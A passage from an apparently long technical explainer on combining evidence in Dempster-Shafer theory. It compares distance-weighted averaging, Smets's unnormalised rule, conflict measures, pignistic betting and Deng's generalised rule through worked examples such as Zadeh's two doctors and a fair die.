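It needs a measure of how far apart two mass functions are. The conflict mass κ is unsuitable, because it can be high even between identical sources. The usual choice is a distance that Jousselme, Grenier and Bossé introduced in 2001:

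d(m₁, m₂) = √( ½ Σ [m₁(A) − m₂(A)] · [m₁(B) − m₂(B)] · |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| ), over all pairs of non-empty sets A and B

The last factor measures how much two sets overlap. It is 1 for identical sets, 0 for disjoint sets, and ½ for {hepatitis} and {hepatitis, cirrhosis}. If all the mass is on single answers, only the terms with A = B remain, so the distance is the square root of half the sum of the squared differences. For the two doctors it is √(½ · (0.99² + 0.99²)) = 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

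Mo and Deng (2014), in *A new combination approach based on improved evidence distance*, set out the steps from distances to weights:

1. Calculate the distance d between every pair of sources.
2. Turn each distance into a similarity, 1 − d.
3. Add up each source's similarities to all the others. The total is its support.
4. Divide each source's support by the sum of all the supports. The result is its weight.

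The weighted average then replaces m̄, and the analyst combines it with itself n − 1 times as before. One of their examples has three sources that roughly agree and one that does not:

| Source | A | B | C | Support | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2.20 | 0.291 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.127 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 2.20 | 0.291 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 2.20 | 0.291 |

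Sources 3 and 4 are identical, so their similarity is 1. The distance between sources 2 and 3 is √(½ · (0.55² + 0.80² + 0.25²)) = 0.71, which gives a similarity of only 0.29. The dissenter ends up with less than half the weight of any other source. The combined results are:

| Rule | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster | 0 | 0.329 | 0.671 |
| Murphy | 0.603 | 0.263 | 0.135 |
| Distance-weighted | 0.806 | 0.048 | 0.146 |

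Because source 2 gave A a mass of exactly 0, Dempster's rule ranks C first, although none of the four sources did. Both averages rank A first, and weighting the sources makes A's lead much larger.

With only two sources, weighting has no effect. The distance between them is the same in both directions, so each gets a weight of one half, and the two doctors' result is the same as under Murphy's rule. A third source can make a large difference. With the scan that gives 0.9 to meningitis added to the two doctors' opinions, Murphy's rule gives 0.859 to meningitis and 0.141 to concussion. Distance weighting cuts the second doctor's weight to 0.03 and raises meningitis to 0.999.

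Martin points out that the distance is generally above zero between an informative source and one that declares total ignorance, although the two do not disagree about anything. A witness who saw nothing may therefore lose weight as if they disagreed with the others. The distance also treats any two different single answers as equally far apart. Mo and Deng adjust it for answers with a natural order, such as the numbers 1 to 5, where a source that reports 2 nearly agrees with one that reports 1. In the four-source example, the adjusted distance lowers A to 0.76.

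### When the majority is wrong

In *Automatic discounting rate computation using a dissent criterion*, Klein and Colot explicitly state the assumption behind such methods: "the majority opinion is the actual one". They discount each source according to its distance from Murphy's average, because the average probably lies near the largest group of agreeing sources. In one simulation, 100 sources divide between two answers, and the number of unreliable sources rises from 0 to 100. Once it passes 50, Klein and Colot relabel the unreliable sources as the reliable ones, because they now hold the majority opinion. At exactly 50, every source gets the same discount and the conflict remains.

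Trusting the majority makes sense if most sources are right most of the time and make their mistakes independently. It works badly when one source has detected something that the others could not. Suppose both doctors give 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to tumour. The scan correctly gives 0.999 to abscess, which the analyst has added to the frame, and 0.001 to tumour. Murphy's rule gives 0.89 to meningitis and 0.11 to abscess. Distance weighting cuts the scan's weight to about 0.005, and the mass on abscess falls below one in a million. A clearer scan finding would be further from the doctors' opinions and so would receive even less weight.

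The majority may also consist of copies. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification*, describe a vehicle with two cameras that film nearly the same forward scene and indicate that it is safe to proceed, while a third camera sees a cyclist. Suppose each forward camera gives 0.8 to "safe", the third gives 0.9 to "danger", and the rest goes to Θ:

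| Cameras | Rule | Safe | Danger | Θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One forward, one side | Murphy | 0.438 | 0.527 | 0.035 |
| Two forward, one side | Murphy | 0.769 | 0.220 | 0.011 |
| Two forward, one side | Distance-weighted | 0.966 | 0.024 | 0.009 |

The second forward camera adds no information but reverses the decision. The same error occurs under Dempster's rule, where danger falls from 0.64 to 0.26. Distance weighting makes the error worse, because a perfect copy has a distance of 0 from its original, so each raises the other's support.

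Wang and colleagues measured the effect on artificial data with three classes, using a baseline that averages the outputs of several views. When they added two near-duplicates of one view, the baseline's confidence on the class identified by that view rose by 5.6 percentage points, while its accuracy on that class fell by 0.4 points. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points on a class that depended on a different view. They also added four replicated views to each of four real datasets. The average accuracy of four existing fusion methods fell by 7.5% to 35.7%, compared with 3.4% for their own method.

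Their method discounts sources that resemble each other and preserves those that differ, because it takes agreement as a sign of duplication. Deng's method also starts from the differences between sources, but it takes agreement as a sign of reliability and so discounts the sources that differ. Two accurate cameras and one camera recorded twice can produce identical masses, so the analyst has to know how the sources obtained their evidence to tell which method is right.

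If the analyst knows that reliable sources share evidence, Denœux's cautious rule is a better choice. Combining a mass function with itself by this rule changes nothing, so if two physicians both give hepatitis 0.7 from the same scan, the combined mass is still 0.7, whereas Murphy's rule gives 0.91. However, Zhou, Cui and colleagues note in *Evidential Information Fusion on Possibilistic Structure* (2026) that the cautious rule works only for sources that leave some mass on Θ, which neither of Zadeh's doctors does.

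### Keeping the disagreement visible

Averaging also hides the conflict. Each doctor was nearly certain of a different diagnosis, but their combined masses of 0.4999, 0.4999 and 0.0002 are the same as if both had been undecided between meningitis and concussion. No mass remains on Θ to show that they disagreed.

*Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* (Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues, 2024) therefore discounts the sources according to how much they conflict, then averages them. Each doctor conflicts with the other to degree 0.99, so each gets a reliability of 0.01. The average then puts 0.99 on Θ and about 0.005 each on meningitis and concussion. A milder setting puts 0.69 on Θ and 0.15 on each diagnosis. The method counts the disagreement only once, when it discounts the sources, because a plain average does not respond to conflict. Combining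 the discounted sources with Dempster's rule instead would count it twice.

They tested the method on five real datasets by replacing one type of input, such as one set of image features, with the same type of input from an example of a different class. They then checked whether the fused uncertainty was higher for the altered cases than for the normal ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the method scored 1.00, 0.80, 0.71, 0.57 and 0.53, while averaging without the discount never exceeded 0.55. The two lowest scores came from datasets where at least one of the inputs was already very uncertain, so replacing an input caused little conflict. Classification accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit was limited to better detection of the altered cases.

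### Results on real data

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*, compared several of these rules on 16 public datasets from biology, medicine and other fields. The sources were three decision trees, each with some randomness in how it split the data. The table gives mean accuracy and the mean F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, both in per cent:

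| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues' method | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Murphy | 80.9 | 77.7 |
| Distance-weighted (Deng) | 80.4 | 77.2 |
| Dubois and Prade | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| Dempster | 80.3 | 76.0 |
| Yager | 78.8 | 74.9 |

Murphy's rule beat Dempster's by less than two points, and weighting by distance did not improve on equal weights, probably because the three trees were trained on the same data in the same way, so there was seldom a faulty source to find. Li and colleagues' own method did much better, but it also had the correct answers to past cases, which the other methods lacked. It groups those cases by type and learns which tree tends to be misleading in each group.

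Learned weights do not always help this much. In *Negation-Aware Weighted Information Fusion for Reliable Evidential Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) discounted each source according to its errors on labelled training data and its uncertainty about the case at hand, then applied Dempster's rule. This raised mean accuracy across eight datasets only from 87.02% to 87.34%. Still, such weights do not depend on the majority being right, so a lone source with a good record can keep its influence.

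Neither experiment could show the effect of an answer missing from the frame, because both define the frame as exhaustive and every test case belongs to one of the listed classes. A suitable test would remove one class from the training data and the frame, but include cases of that class in the test. All the averaging rules would misclassify every one of those cases, because an average of masses on listed answers gives an unlisted answer a plausibility of 0.

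The sources may even agree in such a case. *A protocol for selecting a rule of combination* (El-Mahassni, 2019) warns that treating an incomplete list of cyber attacks as complete can cause a new attack to be misidentified. If several sensors rely on the same library of known attacks, they may all match the new one to the same wrong entry. Distance weighting would then give them all equal weight, and combining the average with itself would make the wrong identification nearly certain.

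## Smets's rule: leaving conflict on the empty set

Philippe Smets's rule combines the sources' masses conjunctively without normalising the result, whereas the averaging rules change the masses and then normalise. The conflict mass stays on the empty set, so m(∅) = κ. For the two doctors, tumour gets 0.0001 and the empty set gets 0.9999. Belief counts only mass on non-empty sets, so belief in the whole frame is 1 − m(∅) = 0.0001, compared with 1 under all the earlier rules.

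The rule is part of the transferable belief model, which Smets (1990) set out as a way to quantify degrees of belief. The model is called transferable because mass is transferred when new evidence arrives. In the murder case, the witness's testimony puts 0.7 on the killer being male, which is the set {Phil, Tom} if they are the only male suspects. When the investigator learns that Phil is innocent, Smets transfers all of the 0.7 to {Tom}.

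Like Dempster's rule, Smets's rule assumes that the sources are reliable and independent, but it interprets a mass differently. In the justification for Dempster's rule, a mass is the probability that a witness is reliable. Two reliable witnesses cannot contradict each other, so conditional probability justifies dividing by 1 − κ. Klawonn and Smets (2013), in *The Dynamic of Belief in the transferable belief model and Specialization-Generalization Matrices*, a conference paper from 1992, stress that the transferable belief model uses no concept of probability. In that model, a mass is an amount of justified support. For the two witnesses who contradicted each other about the killer's sex, Smets's rule leaves the conflicting 0.42 on ∅. Without a probability model, there is no basis for assuming that the 0.42 describes an impossible case, so it does not have to be deleted.

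### Adding sources and taking them out

A quantity called commonality shows why the rule is associative. The commonality of A is the total mass on sets that contain all of A:

q(A) = Σ m(B), over all B ⊇ A

To combine two sources, the analyst multiplies their commonalities for each set A, so q(A) = q₁(A) · q₂(A). The order and grouping of the factors do not affect the product. For the doctors, tumour has a commonality of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and meningitis has 0.99 × 0 = 0. Adding the scan that gives 0.9 to meningitis and 0.1 to Θ leaves a mass of 0.00001 on tumour and 0.99999 on ∅, whichever two sources are combined first.

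Dempster's rule is associative for the same reason, since the division can be done once at the end. But it is undefined when κ = 1, whereas Smets's rule is always defined. If the first doctor becomes certain of meningitis, the empty set gets a mass of 1, which Smets calls a state of complete contradiction. As under Yager's rule, small changes in the masses change the result only slightly.

An analyst can also use commonalities to withdraw a source. Pichon and Denœux describe dividing the combined commonalities by that source's commonalities to recover the combination without it. This works if the source left some mass on Θ, because all its commonalities are then above zero. Suppose the analyst discounted both doctors to a reliability of 0.9 and later learns that the second examined the wrong patient. Dividing by the second doctor's commonalities restores the first doctor's masses exactly.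 This is impossible with the original masses, because the second doctor gives meningitis a commonality of 0 and the analyst would have to divide by zero.

### Two arguments against normalising

*The Nature of the unnormalized Beliefs encountered in the Transferable Belief Model* (Smets, 2013; written in 1992) gives the main case for leaving conflict on the empty set. Smets dates the decision to drop normalisation to a 1980 conversation with Zadeh and Yager, and attributes it to counterexamples like Zadeh's.

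The arguments concern conditioning, which means learning for certain that the true answer lies in some set A. Each mass m(X) moves to X ∩ A. The mass on non-empty subsets of Ā, the set of answers outside A, totals Bel(Ā) and supports none of the remaining answers. Either it goes to the empty set or the analyst redistributes it among the subsets of A.

Suppose the first doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to tumour, and a laboratory test then rules out meningitis. Dempster's normalisation raises the mass on tumour to 1. Smets's rule leaves it at 0.01 and moves the other 0.99 to ∅.

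One argument rests on Smets's definition of the plausibility of a set as the most support that further evidence could justify giving it. Because this is a maximum, conditioning should never increase it. Before the test, the first doctor gave "concussion or tumour" a plausibility of 0.01, and normalising raises it to 1. Smets concedes that the argument is open to question because it depends on a particular definition. A defender of Dempster's rule would question it, because ordinary probabilities routinely rise when evidence eliminates the alternatives.

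The other argument uses a requirement that Smets takes from Peter Gärdenfors's work on belief change. Suppose a random device selects one of two belief functions, Bel′ with probability p and Bel″ with probability 1 − p. Before anyone knows the outcome, the overall belief is the weighted average of the two. Smets requires that conditioning each belief function on any set and then averaging with the same weights give the same result as averaging first and then conditioning on that set.

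The two doctors show how normalisation fails this test. A fair coin decides which doctor's opinion to adopt, and the laboratory test then rules out meningitis:

| Method | Concussion | Tumour | ∅ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without normalising: condition, then average | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.495 |
| Without normalising: average, then condition | 0.495 | 0.010 | 0.495 |
| Normalising: condition, then average | 0.495 | 0.505 | 0 |
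| Normalising: average, then condition | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0 |

Smets's general proof has four steps:

1. Write the new belief in any set X as Bel(X ∪ Ā) − Bel(Ā) + g(Bel(Ā)). The first two terms come from transferring mass to X ∩ A. The function g is whatever share of the stranded mass someone might add back.
2. Put this into the requirement. The first two terms already average correctly and cancel, leaving g(px + (1 − p)y) = p · g′(x) + (1 − p) · g″(y), where x and y are the two stranded masses.
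3. Only linear functions satisfy this equation for every p, x and y, so g(x) = ax + b with constant a and b.
4. The answers in Ā are now impossible, so the new belief in Ā must be 0. Setting X = Ā gives a · Bel(Ā) + b = 0. This has to hold for every value of Bel(Ā), so a and b are both 0 and the redistributed share is zero.

A separate argument also supports assigning the mass left on impossible answers only to ∅. Grouping those answers into one should not change the result, so a single "contradictory state" must receive the mass from all of them. This state cannot overlap any set of answers, because it would then add to that set's plausibility. Only the empty set overlaps nothing, so the state must be ∅.

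The proof rules out less than Smets concludes. Step 1 lets g depend on how much mass is stranded but not on X, so every set must receive the same share. If all the stranded mass instead moves to A as a whole, much as Yager moves conflict to Θ, belief rises only for A and the sets that contain it. In the coin example, both orders give 0.495 to concussion, 0.010 to tumour and 0.495 to {concussion, tumour}, so this treatment also satisfies Gärdenfors's requirement. Only the plausibility argument, which Smets considered open to question, rules it out.

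One can also reject the requirement, since ordinary conditional probability violates it. A Bayesian who learns that the disease is not meningitis treats this as evidence that the coin picked the second doctor, because the first gave only 0.01 to all other diagnoses combined. The probability of the second doctor rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and averaging with the new weights gives the 0.980 for concussion in the last row. The requirement keeps the weights at one half, which ignores that evidence.

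Klawonn and Smets reach the same conditioning rule by a different route. They assume that new evidence can move mass from a set only to its subsets. Of all such transfers that leave Ā with no plausibility, moving m(X) to X ∩ A gives every set the highest plausibility, and so commits the believer to the least. They then derive the combination rule by requiring that pieces of evidence have the same effect in any order. But normalising moves mass from {meningitis} to {tumour}, which is not a subset of it, so their starting assumption excludes normalisation. They also say that their conclusions hold if one normalises afterwards, so the derivation supports transferring and multiplying masses but does not settle whether to normalise the result.

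### What the empty-set mass means

Smets's 1992 paper gives two readings of m(∅), and they go with two ways of building a frame.

A logical frame lists every combination of true and false for a set of statements. The statements "the patient has meningitis", "the patient has concussion" and "the patient has a tumour" give eight combinations. One of them makes all three statements false, so the frame still covers a patient with a brain abscess. Such a frame always contains the truth, but m(∅) can still be positive, and it then measures contradiction within the evidence. If one person says the answer is in A, another says it is not, and the believer trusts both completely, then m(∅) = 1 and the evidence justifies no belief in either claim.

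The arguments against normalising apply to a frame that contains the truth, although people often describe Smets's rule as the rule for an open world. Leaving mass on the empty set allows the frame to be incomplete without assuming that it is.

The other reading applies when someone lists the answers they can think of. Smets divides the logical frame into answers the believer has conceived and answers they have not. By working with only the conceived answers, the believer implicitly, and perhaps wrongly, conditions on the truth being among them. Any mass that would have gone to unconceived answers ends up on the empty set. Suppose a scan gives 0.999 to abscess and 0.001 to tumour. If the list omits abscess, the 0.999 moves to ∅, and in this case it is support for a disease that nobody listed.

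The doctors' 0.9999 arises differently, mostly from multiplying one doctor's support for meningitis by the other's support for concussion. Neither doctor reported any support for something else. The mass on ∅ is almost the same as in the scan example, and the result doesn't show which way it arose. In his 2000 survey for the Society for Imprecise Probability Theory and Applications, Smets still names both the open world and quantified conflict as origins of m(∅), but he sets the open world aside and develops only the conflict interpretation.

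In the fourth-disease test, if the patient has an abscess, Smets's rule puts only 0.0001 on the false claim that the patient has one of the three listed diseases, less than any rule so far. If the patient has meningitis and the second doctor is wrong, the 0.9999 on the empty set misleads only someone who takes it as support for an unlisted disease.

The open-world reading has a further problem when a missing hypothesis is added later. Suppose the analyst adds abscess to the frame after combining the doctors' opinions, and then combines the scan. Because ∅ ∩ {abscess} = ∅, all the mass held back for unconceived diseases stays on the empty set, when one would expect it to support abscess. The result is 0.9999999 on ∅ and 0.0000001 on tumour, with a belief and plausibility of 0 for abscess. Yager's rule gave abscess a plausibility of 0.999 here, and PCR5 gave it a belief of 0.67. Under Smets's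 rule, the mass on ∅ still indicates that something is wrong, but it cannot be moved to the missing disease once someone identifies it. The analyst has to go back to the original evidence, or have included an explicit "none of these" in the frame from the start, as Daniel later recommended.

### Two people and a fair die

Smets's rule can put mass on the empty set even when two sources agree completely and neither supports an answer outside the frame. Suppose two people both believe that a die is fair, and each assigns mass 1/6 to each of the six faces. The products for matching faces sum to 6 × 1/36 = 1/6, so the other 5/6 goes to the empty set. If m(∅) were support for an answer outside the frame, as in the open-world reading, their combined beliefs would be strong evidence that the die will land on an edge.

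More people make it worse. With n of them, each face gets (1/6)ⁿ and the six faces together get 6 × (1/6)ⁿ = 6^(1−n), so:

m(∅) = 1 − 6^(1−n)

Three people give 0.972 and five give 0.9992.

Perhaps the mistake was to give the empty set nothing at the start. Suppose both people allow for an unlisted outcome by putting 0.1 on ∅ and 0.15 on each face. Combining their masses leaves 0.15² = 0.0225 on each face, or 0.135 in all, and 0.865 on ∅. Each of them thought the listed faces nine times as well supported as anything else, but the combination reverses this. It barely helps to be more cautious about the unlisted outcome:

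| Each person's mass on ∅ | From reported doubts about the frame | From support for different faces | Combined m(∅) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.817 | 0.837 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.675 | 0.865 |

In the last row, only 0.19 of the empty-set mass comes from products in which at least one person had reported doubt about the frame. The other 0.675 comes from products such as {1} with {2}. Once both are on ∅, no one can separate them again. (Yong Deng's generalised evidence theory, which takes the sources' own empty-set mass as its starting point, changes the combination rule for such cases.)

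### Does κ measure disagreement?

The die example is also evidence against interpreting m(∅) as disagreement between the sources, because they do not disagree. All the mass on ∅ comes from internal conflict, because each person's support is already divided among six incompatible answers. This effect led Martin to reject κ as a measure of conflict between sources.

*Toward an axiomatic definition of conflict between belief functions*, by Destercke and Burger (2013), takes a different view. It derives the properties a measure of conflict should have from how plain sets conflict. For independent sources, *Several shades of conflict* lists them as follows:

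- The measure is 0 exactly when the sources do not conflict, and 1 exactly when no focal set of one overlaps a focal set of the other.
- It is the same in both directions.
- It does not fall when a source becomes more precise.
- A source that knows nothing adds no conflict beyond what the other source already contains.
- Dividing the frame more finely does not change it.

κ has all five properties, provided that "do not conflict" means that every focal set of one source overlaps every focal set of the other. The two people with the die do not qualify, because {1} and {2} do not overlap. Destercke and Burger also offer a stricter measure, 1 minus the highest plausibility that any single answer has after combination. For the die it is 1 − 1/36 = 0.972, so the two people come out as even more in conflict than κ suggests.

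Martin's own axioms require the conflict between two mass functions to be 0 when they are identical or when one is included in the other, meaning that its focal sets lie inside the other's. One measure that meets both requirements is the Jousselme distance introduced earlier, reduced by the share of one source's focal sets that lie inside a focal set of the other. It gives 0 for the people with the die, as it should. For the two doctors the distance is 0.99, but {tumour} is one of each doctor's two focal sets, so the measure falls to half that, 0.495. Because the measure counts focal sets without regard to their mass, the conflict would rise to 1 if both doctors dropped their 0.01 for tumour and became certain of their own diagnoses.

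These proposals address different questions. κ measures how far the pooled evidence fails to agree on a possible answer, which can happen because the sources disagree or because each is undecided. Anyone checking for a faulty source needs to distinguish these causes. *Several shades of conflict* mentions Liu's suggestion of supplementing κ with a distance. κ is high in both examples, but the distance is 0 for the people with the die (κ = 0.83) and 0.99 for the doctors (κ = 0.9999).

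### An alarm that never switches off

Smets intended m(∅) as a warning, but it can never decrease as sources are combined, because mass never leaves the empty set and each new source can add more. With enough sources that are even slightly undecided, m(∅) will always be high enough to trigger the warning.

Lefèvre and Elouedi (2013), in *How to preserve the conflict as an alarm in the combination*, proposed a repair that mixes Smets's result with Dempster's:

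m(A) = D · m∩(A) + (1 − D) · m⊕(A)

Here m∩ is the conjunctive result, m⊕ is Dempster's, and D is the largest Jousselme distance between any two sources. Dempster's rule assigns no mass to the empty set, so the new m(∅) is D · κ. If κ is 1, Dempster's rule has no result and the method sets m(∅) to 1.

For the people who agree about the die, D = 0, so the method gives Dempster's result of 1/6 for each face and the false alarm disappears. The two doctors disagree, with D = 0.99, so ∅ gets 0.9899, tumour gets about 0.0101, and the alarm remains.

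Lefèvre and Elouedi's main example has five similar sources, each of which gives between 0.50 and 0.60 to one answer and most of the rest to another. A sixth source then gives the favourite no support at all:

| | Five similar sources | With the sixth source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Smets's rule, m(∅) | 0.9317 | 0.9911 |
| Lefèvre and Elouedi's method, m(∅) | 0.1118 | 0.5628 |

A source that really disagrees with the others raises the mass on the empty set, m(∅), by only 6% under Smets's rule, which is too little to notice, but fivefold under the repaired rule. In simulations with random mass functions on three answers, m(∅) under Smets's rule was at least 0.5 even when the sources were close together, and near 1 when there were more than ten sources and the largest distance between them was above 0.5. Under the repaired rule, m(∅) rose almost linearly from 0 to about 0.8 as the largest distance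 grew.

The method improves the warning more than the answer. In the example, the favourite had a mass of 0.66 after the first five sources. Adding the sixth removes practically all of that mass and leaves the runner-up with 0.43, so one source can still rule out an answer that five others prefer. Anyone who sees the warning has to decide whether to accept this. Lefèvre and Elouedi point out that a dissenting source may be a failed sensor or the only one with a clear view of the target.

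Using the largest distance also makes the alarm insensitive to how many sources are on each side. Lefèvre and Elouedi divided 20 sources into two groups, with identical masses within each group. The alarm reached its full level as soon as one source belonged to the other group and stayed there as the proportion changed, so it does not distinguish one dissenter from an even split. Martin noted that the distance also counts ignorance as difference. If a third person with no opinion joins the two who agree about the die, that person's distance from each of them is about 0.65, and the alarm rises from 0 to 0.65 × 0.833 = 0.54 even though nobody disagrees.

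The repaired rule isn't associative either, since D depends on the whole group of sources. An analyst who adds a source has to recalculate from the original masses.

### From beliefs to bets

Most of the doctors' mass is on the empty set, and no treatment corresponds to the empty set. Smets deals with this by separating two levels. At the credal level, from the Latin *credo*, "I believe", a person holds beliefs in the form of a mass function. At the pignistic level, from *pignus*, a bet, they turn it into ordinary probabilities in order to choose an action. The pignistic transformation shares the mass of each set equally among its members and divides by what is not on the empty set:

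BetP(ω) = Σ m(A) / ( |A| · (1 − m(∅)) ), over all sets A that contain the answer ω

In the jaundice case, the three observations left 0.56 on the empty set. Hepatitis gets its own 0.240, half of the 0.036 on {hepatitis, cirrhosis}, and a quarter of the 0.024 on Θ, for a total of 0.264. Dividing this by the remaining 0.44 gives a betting probability of 0.60. The betting probability is 0.29 for cirrhosis and 0.06 each for gallstones and pancreatic cancer.

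The division by 1 − m(∅) is Dempster's normalisation. Dempster's rule applies it immediately after combining the evidence, and Smets applies it just before the bet. Until then, the masses on non-empty sets differ only by that factor, so the betting probabilities are the same as those the transformation gives from Dempster's result. For the two doctors, tumour gets 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 1, so a physician who uses the transferable belief model to choose a treatment will treat the patient for a brain tumour with complete confidence. If m(∅) = 1, the formula gives 0/0, so the betting probabilities are undefined in the same case as Dempster's rule.

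Martin therefore objects that the pignistic transformation ultimately hides the conflict, and says that the rule is unsuitable for applications with a high κ. Smets's rule does let somebody see the 0.9999 on the empty set before the transformation and decline to bet. That is useful, but Dempster's rule offers the same to anyone who reports κ with the result, because multiplying Dempster's masses by 1 − κ recovers Smets's masses on the non-empty sets, as long as κ is below 1.

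Smets derives the equal sharing from an example about drinks. Two friends toss a fair coin, the winner will visit you tonight, and you want to buy the drink that your visitor will prefer. You could work out betting probabilities for each friend and average them, or average your beliefs about the friends and work out betting probabilities from those. Smets requires both methods to give the same probabilities. He adds two milder conditions, that renaming the answers changes nothing and that impossible answers get probability 0. Together, the three conditions determine the transformation.

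This is the same kind of requirement as the one against normalising, and dividing by 1 − m(∅) violates it here too. In the earlier example, after the laboratory test rules out meningitis, the first doctor's masses are 0.01 on tumour and 0.99 on ∅, which gives a betting probability of 1 for tumour. The second doctor's masses give 0.01, so the average is 0.505. Averaging the masses first and then applying the formula gives 0.020. The requirement holds only if both belief functions have the same empty-set mass, as they do when both have none. If a random choice between two opinions is a good reason not to normalise beliefs, it seems to be an equally good reason not to normalise when computing betting probabilities.

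Betting probabilities also depend on how someone lists the options. Smets imagines a guard at a power plant who sees two unfamiliar alarms. According to the manual, one means that circuit C is in one of two states, and the other means that circuit D is in one of three. Knowing nothing else, the guard bets at 1/2 on the first state of C and at 1/3 on the first state of D. The guard then reads on the next page that these two states always occur together. Smets accepts the mismatch because the guard's belief in each state is 0 and only the lists differ. Likewise, adding a disease to the doctors' frame changes the bets wherever mass is on Θ, even if nobody has any evidence for the new disease.

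### Finding the cause before choosing a remedy

Smets's 1992 paper says that the larger m(∅) is, the more seriously the believer should reconsider the evidence, by discounting or removing the least reliable piece, rather than simply going on to bet. It gives no threshold for unacceptable conflict, and it says that deciding what to change takes information from outside the model. By 2007, when there were many more rules for redistributing the conflict, Smets advised examining where it came from, and whether the sources should be combined at all, before picking one of them.

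Martin's survey matches some causes of conflict with remedies. If the frame is incomplete, leaving mass on the empty set is appropriate. If the sources share evidence, the cautious rule or a plain average is better. If a source is unreliable, discounting it beforehand reduces the conflict. If the sources describe different things, nobody should combine them. For the two doctors, this last possibility is the easiest to check. A mix-up of patient files would produce exactly these numbers, and no combination rule could correct it.

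If the files are in order, someone has to ask the doctors how well the symptoms fit their diagnoses. If the symptoms fit meningitis closely and the second doctor had not seen the laboratory results, the likely cause of the conflict is that the second doctor's evidence needs discounting. If both doctors say that their own diagnosis fits badly and was only the best on the list, a missing disease becomes much more likely. The original masses don't show how good the fit is, because a doctor who picks the best of three poor matches and a doctor who recognises a textbook case can both write down 0.99.

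## Deng's generalised evidence theory: empty-set mass from the sources themselves

A doctor who picks the best of three poor matches could report the poor fit directly by putting some mass on the empty set (∅). *Generalized evidence theory* (Deng, 2015) builds on this idea and traces conflict to two causes, unreliable sources and an incomplete frame. If the frame is complete, Deng considers Dempster's rule sufficient, provided the analyst allows for the sources' reliability, for example by weighted averaging. If the frame may be incomplete, a source can put mass on ∅ from the outset, where ∅ stands for whatever lies outside the frame.

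Deng's medical example is pneumonia before SARS appeared, when no list of its causes could have been complete. Deng's *Generalized Evidence Theory* (2014), an earlier preprint, gives a military example. An air force knows that its enemy has fighters of types A, B and C, but not that the enemy has secretly built a type D. When a type D flies past, one radar may report a type A and another a type C. Deng compares this to Zadeh's example of the two doctors.

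Under Smets's rule, mass usually reaches the empty set only during combination. Deng objects that in an open world the sources should assign this mass when they first report. Sources can do that in Smets's model, and Dubois and Prade had allowed it in 1986. The new part of Deng's theory is the rule for combining such reports.

### The generalised combination rule

For two sources, the rule is:

m(∅) = m₁(∅) · m₂(∅)

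m(A) = (1 − m(∅)) · m∩(A) / (1 − κ) for every non-empty A

m(∅) = 1 if κ = 1

The first line multiplies the two sources' masses on ∅. In the second, m∩(A) is the usual conjunctive mass. The conflict mass κ now includes every product that involves either source's mass on ∅, because the intersection of ∅ with any set is ∅. Dividing by 1 − κ normalises the masses on non-empty sets, and multiplying by 1 − m(∅) scales them down to leave room for the mass on ∅. If κ = 1, no mass is left on non-empty sets, and the third line assigns everything to ∅.

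One of Deng's examples has three answers, a, b and c. The table shows the nine products:

| | {a}: 0.2 | {b, c}: 0.1 | ∅: 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **{a}: 0.2** | {a}: 0.04 | ∅: 0.02 | ∅: 0.14 |
| **{b}: 0.2** | ∅: 0.04 | {b}: 0.02 | ∅: 0.14 |
| **∅: 0.6** | ∅: 0.12 | ∅: 0.06 | ∅: 0.42 |

Here κ = 0.94. Smets's rule would leave all of it on the empty set, but the 0.94 has three different origins. Both sources doubt the frame in 0.42 of it, only one does in 0.46, and the other 0.06 is conflict between listed answers. Deng's rule keeps only the 0.42 on ∅. The remaining 0.58 goes to a and b in the ratio of their conjunctive masses, 0.04 to 0.02, so a gets 0.387 and b gets 0.193. (The paper's final line prints 0.347 for a, a misprint.)

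This solves the problem with the fair die, because conflict between listed answers no longer counts as evidence for an unlisted one. When two people each put 0.1 on ∅ and 0.15 on each face, Deng's rule gives each face 0.165 and the empty set 0.01, compared with 0.865 for the empty set under Smets's rule.

The rule in effect applies Dempster's rule to the mass the sources assign within the frame, and separately multiplies the masses they assign to the empty set, which stands for what lies outside the frame. Both calculations are associative, so the whole rule is too.

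### The doctors, with and without doubt

Neither of Zadeh's doctors puts any mass on ∅, so the product of their empty-set masses is 0 and the factor 1 − m(∅) is 1. The rule is then identical to Dempster's and gives tumour a mass of 1.

Suppose instead that each doctor moves 0.1 from the leading diagnosis to ∅. The first now gives 0.89 to meningitis, 0.01 to tumour and 0.1 to ∅, and the second does the same with concussion in place of meningitis. The only non-empty intersection is still tumour, with product 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so κ is still 0.9999. Deng's rule gives m(∅) = 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and tumour gets 0.99 × 0.0001 / 0.0001 = 0.99. Even if each doctor put half of their mass on ∅, tumour would get 0.75.

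The rule therefore does almost nothing to remedy high conflict. It helps only to the extent that both sources already assign mass to ∅, and it ignores the conflict between their diagnoses. The same problem arises with the secret fighter, because each radar has matched the D to a known type and neither has assigned any mass to ∅. If both radars also give 0.01 to B, the rule identifies the aircraft as a B with certainty.

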